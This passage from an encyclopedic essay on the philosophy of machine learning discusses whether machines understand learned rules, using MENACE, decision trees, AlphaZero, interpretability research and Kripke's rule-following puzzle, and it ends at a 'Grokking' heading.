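# Whether a machine understands the rules it has learned

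## Machines that find their own rules

Whether a machine can understand the rules it has learned is a question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence. It concerns machines that learn their tasks through training rather than from finished instructions. Such a machine starts out responding randomly or very crudely, and a training procedure then makes many small adjustments that raise its score on examples or bring it more reward. The result is a learned rule, a way of turning inputs into outputs that no one wrote down for the machine. Chatbots, translation programs and image recognisers all work this way today, and their makers often cannot say what rule the machine has learned. This raises the questions of whether the machine understands the rule and whether people's inability to explain it has any bearing on the answer.

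### Written rules and learned rules

The older way to get a machine to do something is to write the rules by hand. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described the usual method, which is to ask a person who can do the job how they do it, then translate the answer into a table of instructions.

A person who knows noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) might offer two rules: to complete three in a row when possible, and otherwise to block an opponent who is about to do so. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Machine Learning Explained*, simulated a player that moved first, followed these two rules and otherwise chose at random. Against a perfect opponent, it drew 82% of its games and lost the rest, whereas purely random play lost 76%. When this program blocks a threat, anyone can find the instruction responsible, because a person wrote it.

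### MENACE

Donald Michie's *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963) describes a machine that learns the same game and contains no such instruction. Michie was a lecturer in surgical science at Edinburgh and, according to Brooks, had little hope of getting time on a computer, so he built the machine from matchboxes. He named it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine.

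MENACE always moves first. Each position that it can meet on its turn has its own matchbox, with a drawing of the position on the front. Positions that are rotations or reflections of one another share a box, which left Michie with 287 boxes. (Brooks and others who have rebuilt the machine count 304: one for the first turn, 12 for the second, 108 for the third and 183 for the fourth. On the fifth turn only one square remains, so there is nothing to choose. The discrepancy makes no difference to how the machine works.)

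Each box holds coloured beads, and each colour stands for a move. To get MENACE's move, an operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. A V-shaped partition catches the first bead to arrive, and its colour determines the move. The operator leaves the box open, the human opponent replies, and the process repeats until the game ends. MENACE learns through changes to the beads after each game. After a loss, the operator removes the selected bead from every box used. After a draw, the operator returns each selected bead to its box with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more.

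For example, symmetry leaves only three different opening moves on the empty board (a corner, a side or the centre). The box for that board starts with four beads for each, 12 in all. If the first bead drawn means "corner", the box then changes as follows.

| Result of the game | "Corner" beads | All beads in the box | Chance of opening in a corner next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any game | 4 | 12 | 33% |
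| Win | 7 | 15 | 47% |
| Draw | 5 | 13 | 38% |
| Loss | 3 | 11 | 27% |

The other two moves keep their four beads each, but the win lowers each one's chance from 4 in 12 to 4 in 15. In general, if a move has n of the N beads in a box, its chance becomes (n + 3)/(N + 3) after a win, (n + 1)/(N + 1) after a draw and (n − 1)/(N − 1) after a loss.

Boxes for later turns start with fewer beads per move, first three, then two, then one. Michie wanted the odds of late moves to change fastest, because a late move is probably more responsible for the result than an early one. In a fourth-turn box with three moves and one bead for each, a single loss cuts the chance of the move played from 1 in 3 to zero, and a single win raises it to 4 in 6. A box can also run out of beads, in which case MENACE resigns. Oliver Child, who described his own copy in Chalkdust's *Menace*, played a software version against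 a perfect opponent, and it lost so often that some of its boxes emptied.

Anyone can open MENACE's boxes and count every bead, but Michie put no rules of strategy into them. He supplied the list of positions, the legal moves, the symmetries and the rewards, which is a fair amount of human knowledge, but not "block the opponent" or even "get three in a row". Brooks stresses that MENACE has no concept of three in a row. If training fills one box with beads for the move that completes a diagonal, that training doesn't change another box in which the winning move completes a column. A well-trained MENACE has a surplus of beads of the right colour in each of many separate boxes instead of a blocking rule.

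How well MENACE plays depends heavily on its opponents in training. Brooks trained simulated copies for 4,000 games each. A copy trained against a perfect player came to draw every game with it, usually after about 200 games. Against a weaker player, which moved at random a quarter of the time, the same copy won 38% of its games and lost 14%. It had never won in training, so no win had ever added beads to a winning move. A copy trained against the weaker player did better overall, losing 2% of its games to that player and 1% to the perfect one. Researchers call correct performance on cases outside the training data generalisation. MENACE has very little of it beyond the symmetries, because a box that no training game opened still holds the beads it started with.

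### Neural networks and language models

As Michie noted, a box for every case works only when there are few enough choice-points to list one by one. Nobody could list every photograph or every sentence. A neural network is a program that needs no boxes. It turns its input into a list of numbers, then multiplies and adds them to produce further lists until it reaches an output. Most of the numbers it multiplies by are weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what the network has learned, as the bead counts do in MENACE. The important difference from MENACE is that different inputs share the same weights. Adjusting them for one example therefore changes the response to many others, including inputs that never came up in training, which gives the network a chance to generalise.

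A toy network with two weights can illustrate a single adjustment. Let the inputs be 2 and 1 and the weights 0.5 and −0.2. The output is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8. Suppose the right answer is 1, so the output is 0.2 too low. The training procedure squares the error, giving 0.04, and calculates how steeply the squared error would change with each weight. The slopes are −0.8 for the first weight and −0.4 for the second. Each weight then moves a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.05, the weights become 0.54 and −0.18, and the output rises to 0.9, halving the error. The first weight moves further because its input is larger, which gives it more influence on the output.

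Large modern networks have billions of weights, arranged in many layers. An extra operation between layers, commonly one that sets negative numbers to zero, keeps the whole stack from reducing to a single weighted sum. Training repeats the adjustment over a vast number of examples. Nobody chooses the value of a particular weight for what it will contribute to the task. Developers check whether the network has generalised by testing it on examples they held back from training. A network that has only memorised its training examples will do well on those and badly on the held-back ones.

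A language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The text itself supplies the right answers, so the training program can compare each prediction with what actually comes next and adjust the weights. Further training normally follows, on examples of good responses or with rewards for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for specific tasks. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, a model arrives at its own strategies during training, and those strategies are inscrutable to its developers when training ends. The developers can print out every weight, just as Michie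 could count every bead, but the weights, unlike his matchboxes, have no drawings to show what they are for.

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network represents and computes internally. Much of it looks for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to one kind of thing in the input, such as references to Texas. Researchers also train probes, which are small separate models that read a particular piece of information from the network's internal activity, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers need to intervene by changing the internal activity and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located and found that features for Texas were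 active as the model worked out the answer, "Austin". When the researchers swapped in the features for California, the answer became "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step. Even on short prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand what it found for a prompt of tens of words.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

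An old objection holds that a machine can contain only the rules that people put there. Ada Lovelace raised it in the 1840s in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She denied that the engine could originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." In her view, the engine could produce answers that nobody had yet worked out, but somebody had to know the series of operations that would produce them.

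The physicist Douglas Hartree revived the remark in 1949 while protesting against the phrase "electronic brain". *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves's history of the controversy, quotes Hartree's view that the designer and the operator must do all the thinking beforehand, although he left open whether some later machine might learn. Turing had already addressed the point in a 1947 lecture, which Gonçalves also discusses. Turing granted that people had so far given computers only jobs they had thought out in detail, but asked whether people must always use them that way. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and he thought that letting it alter its own instructions would provide the mechanism.

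In his 1950 paper, Turing first replies that machines often surprised him, because a person who knows some facts does not automatically see everything that follows from them. This does little to answer Lovelace, who had already allowed for unknown results. Learning machines are the better reply, and *Turing's Responses to Two Objections* (Abramson, 2008) argues that Lovelace's objection is what explains their importance to Turing. He estimated that writing a program for an adult mind by hand might occupy about sixty people for fifty years. He suggested writing one for something like a child's mind and then teaching it, partly through signals of reward and punishment that make the preceding actions more or less likely to recur. MENACE used reward and punishment in this way about a decade later.

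A learning machine changes only some of its rules, which Turing described as humbler and temporary. He was answering an apparent contradiction, since a machine's rules of operation should determine how it behaves whatever happens to it. In MENACE, the operator follows the same procedure in every game (find the box, draw a bead, add or remove beads), while the bead counts change. In a neural network, the arithmetic and the training procedure stay fixed while the weights change.

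Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the user tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He therefore found it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. He noted in a footnote that Lovelace's own sentence does not contain the word "only".

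Michie specified every step MENACE's operator takes, so a defender of Lovelace can answer that people still ordered everything. But they ordered only the training procedure, not the strategy it produced. The distinction matters less for MENACE, because people know how to play noughts and crosses perfectly and could have written out the instructions. Neural networks are a harder case for the objection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that leading systems have reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. No engineer had a table of instructions for solving such problems to give them. If the objection means that somebody must already know the rule a machine uses, it is false. But a machine could reach a rule that no person knew and still understand it no better than the matchboxes understand noughts and crosses.

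### Three separate questions

People easily confuse three questions about a learned rule. The first is whether people can explain it. The answer depends partly on who is trying, and philosophers call a system opaque to someone who cannot grasp its workings well enough to explain what it does. The second is whether the machine understands the rule, which depends on what understanding requires. The third is whether the machine's internal states are about anything, as a belief about Paris is about Paris. Philosophers call this property intentionality.

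People can explain MENACE completely, but hardly anyone would say that it understands the game. Its beads stand for squares on the board only because Michie assigned a colour to each square. People can explain rather little about how a large language model works, and they dispute whether it understands anything and whether its states are about anything. MENACE shows that a machine people can fully explain need not understand anything, but it is not evidence for or against understanding in a machine they cannot explain.

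## What people cannot explain about a learned rule

People who say that nobody can explain what a machine has learned may mean one of several things. The company that owns the machine may be keeping the rule secret. The rule may be open to inspection but too long for anyone to read, or it may be short enough to read and still baffling. Philosophers call all of these opacity, and they usually start from a definition that Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, wrote with computer simulations in mind.

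### Humphreys's definition

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of those elements at once.

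The definition is relative to a person and a time, so a process may be opaque to a student in September and clear to the same student in June. E can also vary from person to person. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof, which one person counts as part of the justification and another finds too trivial to include.

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that by "impossible" Humphreys means impossible in practice, given a person's limited time, money and computing power. It is logically possible for a person to work through a neural network by hand. But a network with a billion weights typically performs about a billion multiplications to produce one piece of text, which would take a person about 32 years at one multiplication per second without sleep.

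Taken literally, Humphreys's definition counts a process as opaque to anyone who does not know every relevant element of it. Most people could not list everything relevant about how their fridge works, so it would count as opaque to them. Humphreys lets readers define partial and full opacity for themselves.

A bigger difficulty is that someone can know every element of a learned rule and still be unable to explain it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes an earlier wording of Humphreys's, from 2004, in which a simulation is opaque because most of its steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification". That doesn't fit a neural network very well, because its developers can inspect every weight but don't understand how the weights together produce correct answers. The 2009 definition covers this if E includes facts about how the parts work together, but then it depends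 mostly on which facts count as "relevant". For learned rules, the plainer definition given earlier works better, because its criterion is whether a person can explain the rule, however many of its elements they know.

### Secrecy, training, size and missing concepts

Suppose a bank's computer turns down a credit card application, and the bank will not say why. The rule is opaque to the applicant, although the bank could find out the reasons. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this shallow opacity and treats it as a matter of power. A bank can be just as secretive about a rule an employee wrote by hand, so shallow opacity has little to do with machine learning.

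A rule can also be opaque because the person looking at it lacks the training to read it. A programmer can easily read a page of code that means nothing to someone who has never learned to program.

Size is a different obstacle to explanation. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) describes a program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in 1977 for playing the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had no complete set of rules for this ending, so he had a machine work backwards through all four million positions and store the best move for each in a table. Anyone who knows chess can read an entry, but reading all of them at one per second would take about 46 days, and the reader would still not have found a strategy in the table.

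In the remaining case, the rule uses distinctions for which people have no concept. Humphreys came to see this as the special problem with neural networks, which he named representational opacity. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives an example from psychiatry. When researchers prepare brain scans for a program by hand, a psychiatrist helps them choose measurements that matter in psychiatry, such as the thickness of the cortex. A neural network can instead construct its own measurements from the raw image by taking weighted sums over small regions and combining the results. These measurements may predict the diagnosis well, but a psychiatrist may have no word for what they measure and no way to tell whether they have anything to do with illness. Some networks have sorted medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical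 information that happened to be in them.

The remedies differ. A court order could end the bank's secrecy, and a programming course would help the person who cannot read code. Neither would shorten Thompson's table or give the psychiatrist a missing concept.

Philosophers disagree about whether opacity belongs to the machine or to the person. According to Facchini and Termine, most researchers who try to make AI explainable implicitly treat it as an intrinsic property of the system, a by-product of its complexity. Müller describes it as a relation between a person and a system. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that standard accounts put too much weight on people's limitations, and that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from them. These positions are closer than they look, because a network's structure can cause its opacity even though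 opacity is a relation between the network and a person. Similarly, a shelf can be out of everyone's reach because of its height, although being out of reach is a relation between the shelf and people's arms.

### How a network learned and what it learned

People may be unable to explain the rule a neural network has learned, or how training produced it. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) use "prediction opacity" to mean not knowing which real-world patterns the finished network has encoded, and "learning opacity" to mean not understanding how the weights developed during training. In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge similarly distinguished what a network learns from how it learns.

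Someone can know the procedure for each training step without understanding what thousands of steps will do. The procedure itself is not mysterious, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first machine-learning class often have to write it themselves. Stein and Raidl give three reasons why knowing the procedure does not remove learning opacity.

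The first reason is that the outcome can depend heavily on the weights a network starts with. They compare this to a ball on the ridge of a roof, where a tiny nudge decides which side it rolls down. The second is feedback, since each adjustment changes the weights the next one starts from. In the two-weight network described earlier, the first adjustment halved the error. That also halved the slopes, from −0.8 and −0.4 to −0.4 and −0.2, so the next adjustment would be half as large. Anyone can follow this with two weights, but not with billions that all affect one another's slopes. The third reason is that how training goes depends on the data, so an explanation that holds for one set of examples may fail for another.

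Researchers are still trying to explain several results of this process. In one, called grokking, a network that has only memorised its training examples suddenly begins to generalise after much further training. Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because nobody could remove its three sources without changing how networks learn. This is convincing for the exact value of each weight but less convincing for broad patterns such as grokking, since people can often explain a general trend in a system whose details they cannot predict.

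People can sometimes discover what a network learned without knowing how it learned it. Particle physicists trained networks to pick out signs of a hypothetical new particle in simulated data, then adjusted the data to remove information about a chosen quantity. For one version of the particle, the network could no longer pick it out once the physicists removed information about its mass. For another version, the network still had some success without the mass, but did no better than chance when they also removed information about a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly out. These tests identified the information the networks relied on without tracing how their weights had changed during training. It helped that the physicists already had names for both quantities. The method is much less helpful when a network relies on something nobody has thought of measuring.

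### An opaque search with a checkable result

An opaque machine can also produce a proof that people can check. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution its AI agents had found to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. It showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer has checked the proof, and anyone with the skill and patience can check any step of it. Nobody can explain in comparable detail what happened inside the networks that found it, but the proof's validity doesn't depend on such an explanation, just as the validity of a mathematician's proof doesn't depend on a record of the mathematician's brain.

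Duede (2022) argues that when a network suggests an idea and scientists then test it in the usual way, the network's opacity need not weaken the result. The argument uses an older distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone comes upon an idea (the context of discovery) and what justifies accepting it (the context of justification).

Many learned rules come with no steps for a person to check. A network that reads X-rays, for example, gives only a result for each image. Doctors can compare these results with what they later find in the patients, which gives good evidence of reliability but doesn't explain why the network reached a given result. Even when there is a proof to check, it may be so long that a person can confirm every line and still have little idea why the theorem is true.

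### The chess tree

Rules learned without a neural network can also be opaque, and one of the clearest examples came from a class exercise. In 1978 Donald Michie, the inventor of MENACE, taught a graduate course at Stanford and asked for a program that could learn to classify positions in a chess ending. Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor from Sydney, tried the exercise and produced ID3, a program that learns decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart that starts with a question about the case. Each answer leads to another question or to a verdict.

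Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, explains how ID3 works. It takes a small sample from a large collection of classified cases and builds a tree that gets every case in the sample right. It then tries the tree on other cases, adds the ones the tree gets wrong to the sample, and builds a new tree from scratch using the enlarged sample. A really hard problem may take 19 or 20 rounds.

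Quinlan went on to a harder question about the ending in which a king and rook face a king and knight. He wanted to determine whether the side with the rook has a move after which it can capture the knight or give checkmate, whatever the reply. Chess masters can take up to half a minute over such a position and occasionally get it wrong. People contributed a good deal to the solution, because Quinlan had to work out 49 attributes for describing a position. From 715 examples, ID3 then produced a tree with 177 nodes in 34 seconds. The tree ran five times faster than the best program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken him months.

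The tree was accurate, but Michie reports that it was "a total blackout" to a chess master, who could make no sense of it. His laboratory in Edinburgh had the same problem with other chess endings, as did colleagues in industry who were finding faults in circuit boards. This is testimony rather than an experiment, and Michie does not say how long anyone studied the tree or whether they tried to answer questions about it.

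The blackout seems to have occurred because the tree lacked a plan that a chess player could recognise. Its questions came in whatever order sorted the examples well, and a group of them need not have added up to any idea about chess. Secrecy played no part, and neither did size on the scale of Thompson's table, since a 177-node flowchart fits on a few sheets of paper. People could follow the search that produced the tree but not the tree itself, which is the reverse of the Navier–Stokes case, where they can follow the proof but not the search that led to it.

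Some learned rules turn out differently. Michie also reports a 1970s University of Illinois project in which a program learned to diagnose 19 soybean diseases from 307 cases. It misdiagnosed only one of 376 new plants. Plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen had supplied rules from his own knowledge that got 83% right, and after hard work he raised that to 93%. He could read the program's rules and adopted them in place of his own.

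### Shapiro's remedy

Alen Shapiro, a doctoral student in Edinburgh, tried to get machines to learn chess rules that players could follow. In *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, Shapiro (1983) had chess experts divide a problem into smaller ones before any learning began. Each small problem had to be something a player would recognise, such as whether White's king is in check in a way that delays the pawn. ID3 then learned a separate tree for each, and a top-level tree combined their outputs.

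Shapiro's hardest test was an ending in which White has a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and rook. Gaines reports in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs* that White wins 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions. Shapiro's solution had nine sub-problems, each with four to seven attributes, and 122 nodes in all. It classified every position correctly, although players of international master standard regarded the problem as difficult.

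The solution was only moderately smaller than Quinlan's tree, with 122 nodes against 177, and the comparison is rough because the two were for different endings. The division into recognisable parts probably mattered more than the size. Gaines found Shapiro's nine trees fairly difficult to understand one at a time and incomprehensible when combined into one, which supports this view.

Gaines then changed the form of the rules. His program, Induct, produces a default verdict with exceptions, some of which have exceptions of their own. For an easier version of the rook and knight problem, with 647 cases, ID3 produced a large tree that would be tedious to put into words. Induct's version of the rule is short. The side with the knight is safe unless its king, the rook and the knight stand in line, the rook bears on both the king and the knight, and two conditions about distances hold. The default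 covers 613 cases, and the exceptions cover the other 34.

Induct also produced a compact solution to Shapiro's ending without his division into sub-problems, though it still relied on the 36 attributes that he and the experts had worked out. But a rule that seems impossible to explain in one form can be explainable in another, so an expert's failure to follow a tree doesn't prove that it can't be explained.

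### Michie's three criteria and a test on students

In 1988 Michie set out three criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbols, such as explicit rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach the rule to people, who must then do better than they would by studying the examples alone. MENACE and neural networks meet the weak criterion. ID3's chess tree meets the strong one, but it fails the ultra-strong one if the chess master's reaction was typical.

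The ultra-strong criterion went untested for decades, partly because researchers had no agreed way to measure whether a person has understood a rule. The computer scientist Stephen Muggleton and colleagues borrowed one from school reading tests. People study a rule briefly and then try to apply it to new cases, and the share they get right measures how comprehensible the rule is.

In December 2016 the team tried this on 43 students at the University of Osnabrück, all with a background in logic and programming. The rule was the family relation "grandparent", disguised as a reaction between chemical substances. A program called Metagol had learned the rule from examples and expressed it in four lines of logic.

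One group of 22 students first saw only the examples. They tried to work out the rule and answered seven questions about new cases. Thirteen wrote down a rule, and one of them was right. The other 21 students averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a second test.

Practice might explain some of that gain, but probably not most of it. A second group of 21 students, who saw the rules straight away, averaged 4.33 on their first attempt, compared with 1.76 for the first group when it worked from examples. Students therefore learned from the machine a rule that nearly all of them had failed to find. However, the rule was easy to teach because it was only four lines long and the students already knew what a grandparent is.

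An earlier experiment with 78 students suggests that this familiarity matters. The students read short logic programs for relations such as "grandfather" and "ancestor", with the real names removed. Those who could give a program a sensible name also answered more questions about it correctly. The name may have helped them, or the better students may have been good at both tasks. But in a pilot study, some students wrote names beside the programs without being asked, perhaps because they found it easier to work with a rule once they recognised it.

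### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

A much harder test is whether people can learn from a neural network something that no person already knows. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, in a 2025 *PNAS* study. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and became stronger than any human player.

The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that might correspond to chess concepts. They kept a candidate only if they could teach it to another network that lacked it, and if it seemed to go beyond what appears in human games. The concepts had no names, so the researchers could not write a lesson about them. Instead, they gave four leading grandmasters puzzles made from positions that illustrated each concept. The grandmasters solved some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's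 choices in others, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

The study had only four players, and practice may account for part of their improvement. It shows that the grandmasters learned something, but not that they could explain it, because people can get better at choosing moves without being able to say what they have learned. Even so, some of what AlphaZero had learned apparently stopped being opaque to the best players in the world once someone found suitable examples.

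### How far research has reduced opacity

By late 2026, interpretability research had clarified parts of some networks, but no large network as a whole. Researchers could find features in a network and change them to confirm that they affect its answers, as Anthropic did with Texas and California. In the AlphaZero study, researchers also taught people some of the network's concepts. These successes were limited to particular answers and concepts. Nobody could state, in a form a person could follow, the complete rule by which a large language model turns text into more text.

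Philosophers writing in 2026 still treat opacity as an open problem. Stein and Raidl say that prediction opacity has been widely studied, while learning opacity remains largely underexplored. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* discusses whether astronomers should insist on models that people can interpret, and links opacity to worries about reliability. Ratti is more hopeful, and argues that scientists keep meaningful control over important parts of a machine-learning system even when they cannot follow how it represents its data.

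### Is a rule that nobody can follow knowledge?

Michie and Quinlan drew a stronger conclusion from the chess tree. Gaines quotes Quinlan as writing in 1991, in agreement with Michie, that such a structure "does not qualify as knowledge". They argued that a description counts as knowledge only if it is correct, a machine can compute with it, and a human being can take it in and use it. In their view, the tree fails the last condition because no human being can take it in, however well it classifies positions.

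The second premise is doubtful, since Gaines showed that a baffling tree for a simpler problem had a short equivalent. The first premise has a deeper problem, because its last requirement concerns the audience. AlphaZero's network was the same before and after four grandmasters studied its choices, but if Michie and Quinlan are right, one of its concepts could have become knowledge because the grandmasters learned it. The requirement also gives different answers for different audiences. A pathologist could follow the soybean rules, but someone who had never seen a soybean plant could not, even though the same program produced the rules for both.

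A possible defence is that the form of a rule is a fact about the machine, and perhaps some forms are closer to human thought than others. When Gaines turned a tree into a default with exceptions, the verdicts stayed the same, but a machine running the new version would go through different steps. Michie said that rules in a form people can follow fit the "human window". In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino take this idea as a hint about what a machine's representations might have to be like to count as equivalent to human cognition. A program can play an ending from an enormous table with hardly any calculation, or by an enormous search with hardly any table. People cannot do either, so they rely on a modest number of patterns and a modest amount of thought.

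That is an interesting claim about machines, but it differs from Michie and Quinlan's. It would have to rest on how a compact, well-organised rule helps the machine that uses it. For example, such a rule might carry over better to unfamiliar positions. Researchers could test that without asking whether people find the rule readable.

Michie's standard makes better sense as a requirement for machines that people have to supervise. He was thinking of the software that controls nuclear power stations and the American system that warns of nuclear attack. He accepted black boxes in some applications, but not in these. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) warn that computer systems that do not fit the human window will become impossible to control. An operator who has a few minutes to decide whether to believe a warning of nuclear attack must be able to follow the reasons behind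 it, whatever the machine itself knows.

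## Following a rule and merely conforming to it

Whether or not people can read it, a learned rule may belong to a machine in several ways. A planet goes round the Sun in an ellipse, in agreement with Kepler's first law, but the law only describes the orbit. If the planet strayed from it, astronomers would look for an unseen body or revise the law. They would not say the planet had made a mistake. A pocket calculator is more closely tied to its rule. It embodies addition, because engineers designed its circuits to produce the sum of the numbers entered. A pupil learning to add can also treat addition as a standard that an answer can meet or miss. When a teacher marks an answer wrong, the pupil can see that it was wrong, work it out again and perhaps notice the same mistake in a classmate's book.

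Philosophers usually say that someone like the pupil follows a rule, while the planet merely conforms to one. It is hard to say what the pupil has that the planet lacks. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to continue number series and has passed every test with numbers below 1,000. Asked to go on adding 2 past 1,000, he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, he replies that he was going on in the same way. The teacher can repeat the instruction or explain it, but the pupil may interpret the words of the explanation in his own way too.

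Wilfrid Sellars met a similar obstacle in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954). If learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, the learner would first have to understand the rules. Those rules would be stated in a language with rules of its own, and so on without end. Sellars therefore described a kind of behaviour between conforming and obeying, which he called pattern-governed. A honeybee has no idea of its dance as a whole, but the pattern helps to explain the steps, because dances of that shape led other bees to food and so survived. In later work he applied the idea to children. Parents have a standard for what a child ought to say when shown something red, and they train the child to meet it well before the child could recognise it. Eventually the child learns to apply the standard to other people.

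Machine learning looks much like the early part of this upbringing, since the trainers set the standard and the machine need not recognise it. It is unclear whether anything in the machine, or in how people treat it, corresponds to the later part.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) turned Wittgenstein's remarks into a puzzle about people who add perfectly well. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now has to work out 68 + 57. The answer seems obviously to be 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus":

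x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. According to the sceptic, the person should answer 5 to go on as before.

Kripke calls this suggestion wild, but if it is false, some fact about the person ought to make it false. In looking for that fact, the sceptic allows the person perfect access to everything in their own mind and past behaviour, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Kripke's claim is therefore stronger than the familiar point that finite data fit many curves, because even complete knowledge of the person is supposed to leave open which rule they meant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* separates two demands on a candidate fact. It must make it true that the person meant plus instead of quus,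 and it must show why they ought to answer 125, not just predict that they will.

Kripke considers several candidates for the fact that makes it true that a person meant plus rather than quus. A general instruction in the head, such as "count both piles together", is open to the same doubt, since "count" might have meant something that agrees with counting only for small piles. A mental image or a special feeling can also fit more than one function. The most popular candidate is the person's disposition to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. But nobody has a disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions fixed what a person meant, someone who regularly forgot to carry would be correctly following a rule with odd results.

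### Kripke on machines

Another proposal is that a person means plus because something in them works like a machine that embodies addition. Kripke answers that if the machine is a program, it is a text that the sceptic can reinterpret. If it is a physical object, it can handle only finitely many numbers, and it can break. When a gear slips or a wire melts, the machine gives a wrong answer but still obeys the laws of physics, so physics alone does not make the answer wrong. Kripke holds that a malfunction is a departure from what the designer intended. If the designer had wanted the gear to slip at that point, the same machine would be working correctly. The standard for the machine therefore comes from somebody's intentions, which are what the sceptic was asking about.

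Kripke's designer at least had a program in mind. People who train a neural network choose a training objective, which is a formula for scoring outputs, and leave the program to be found. That gives two possible standards where Kripke had one, the objective and what the developers want, and they can conflict. A language model's first training objective rewards it for predicting the next piece of text. If most of the training pages that contain a certain sum get it wrong, a model that produced the right total would score worse than one that copied the error, even though developers hoping for a useful product would want the right total. The objective also gives no score to cases outside the training data, which are the ones Kripke's puzzle is about.

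An obvious reply is to look inside the machine and see which rule it uses. Nobody can yet do this thoroughly with a person's brain, but researchers have done it with a small neural network.

### A network that adds on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer neural network to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions (113 × 113) and tested it on the rest. They entered the numbers as arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

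The rule it found treats numbers as positions on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is worth 30 degrees. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees, and five hours are another 150. Together they make 420 degrees, or 60 after dropping a full turn, which is two o'clock. So on a clock 9 + 5 = 2. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, the two numbers that fix a point on the circle. It can get the cosine and sine of the total from two formulas in school trigonometry:

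cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is 0.5. Putting these in gives

cos(x + y) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(x + y) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. Every possible answer then gets a score, the cosine of the gap between its angle and the total's. The answer 2 has no gap and scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 are 30 degrees away and score 0.87, and 8, directly opposite, scores −1. The highest score wins.

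The real network uses five circles at once, each with 113 positions instead of 12. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14 positions on one circle and 35, 41, 42 or 52 on the others. A single circle would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. On the circle with steps of 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 lands one position from the right one, since 8 × 14 = 112, and scores 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. If all five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and that wrong one about 1.4.

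There is unusually good evidence for this account, in which the network uses trigonometry that nobody had given it. A weighted sum of the predicted cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output increased the network's error significantly, while removing everything except the five cut the error by 70%.

### Grokking

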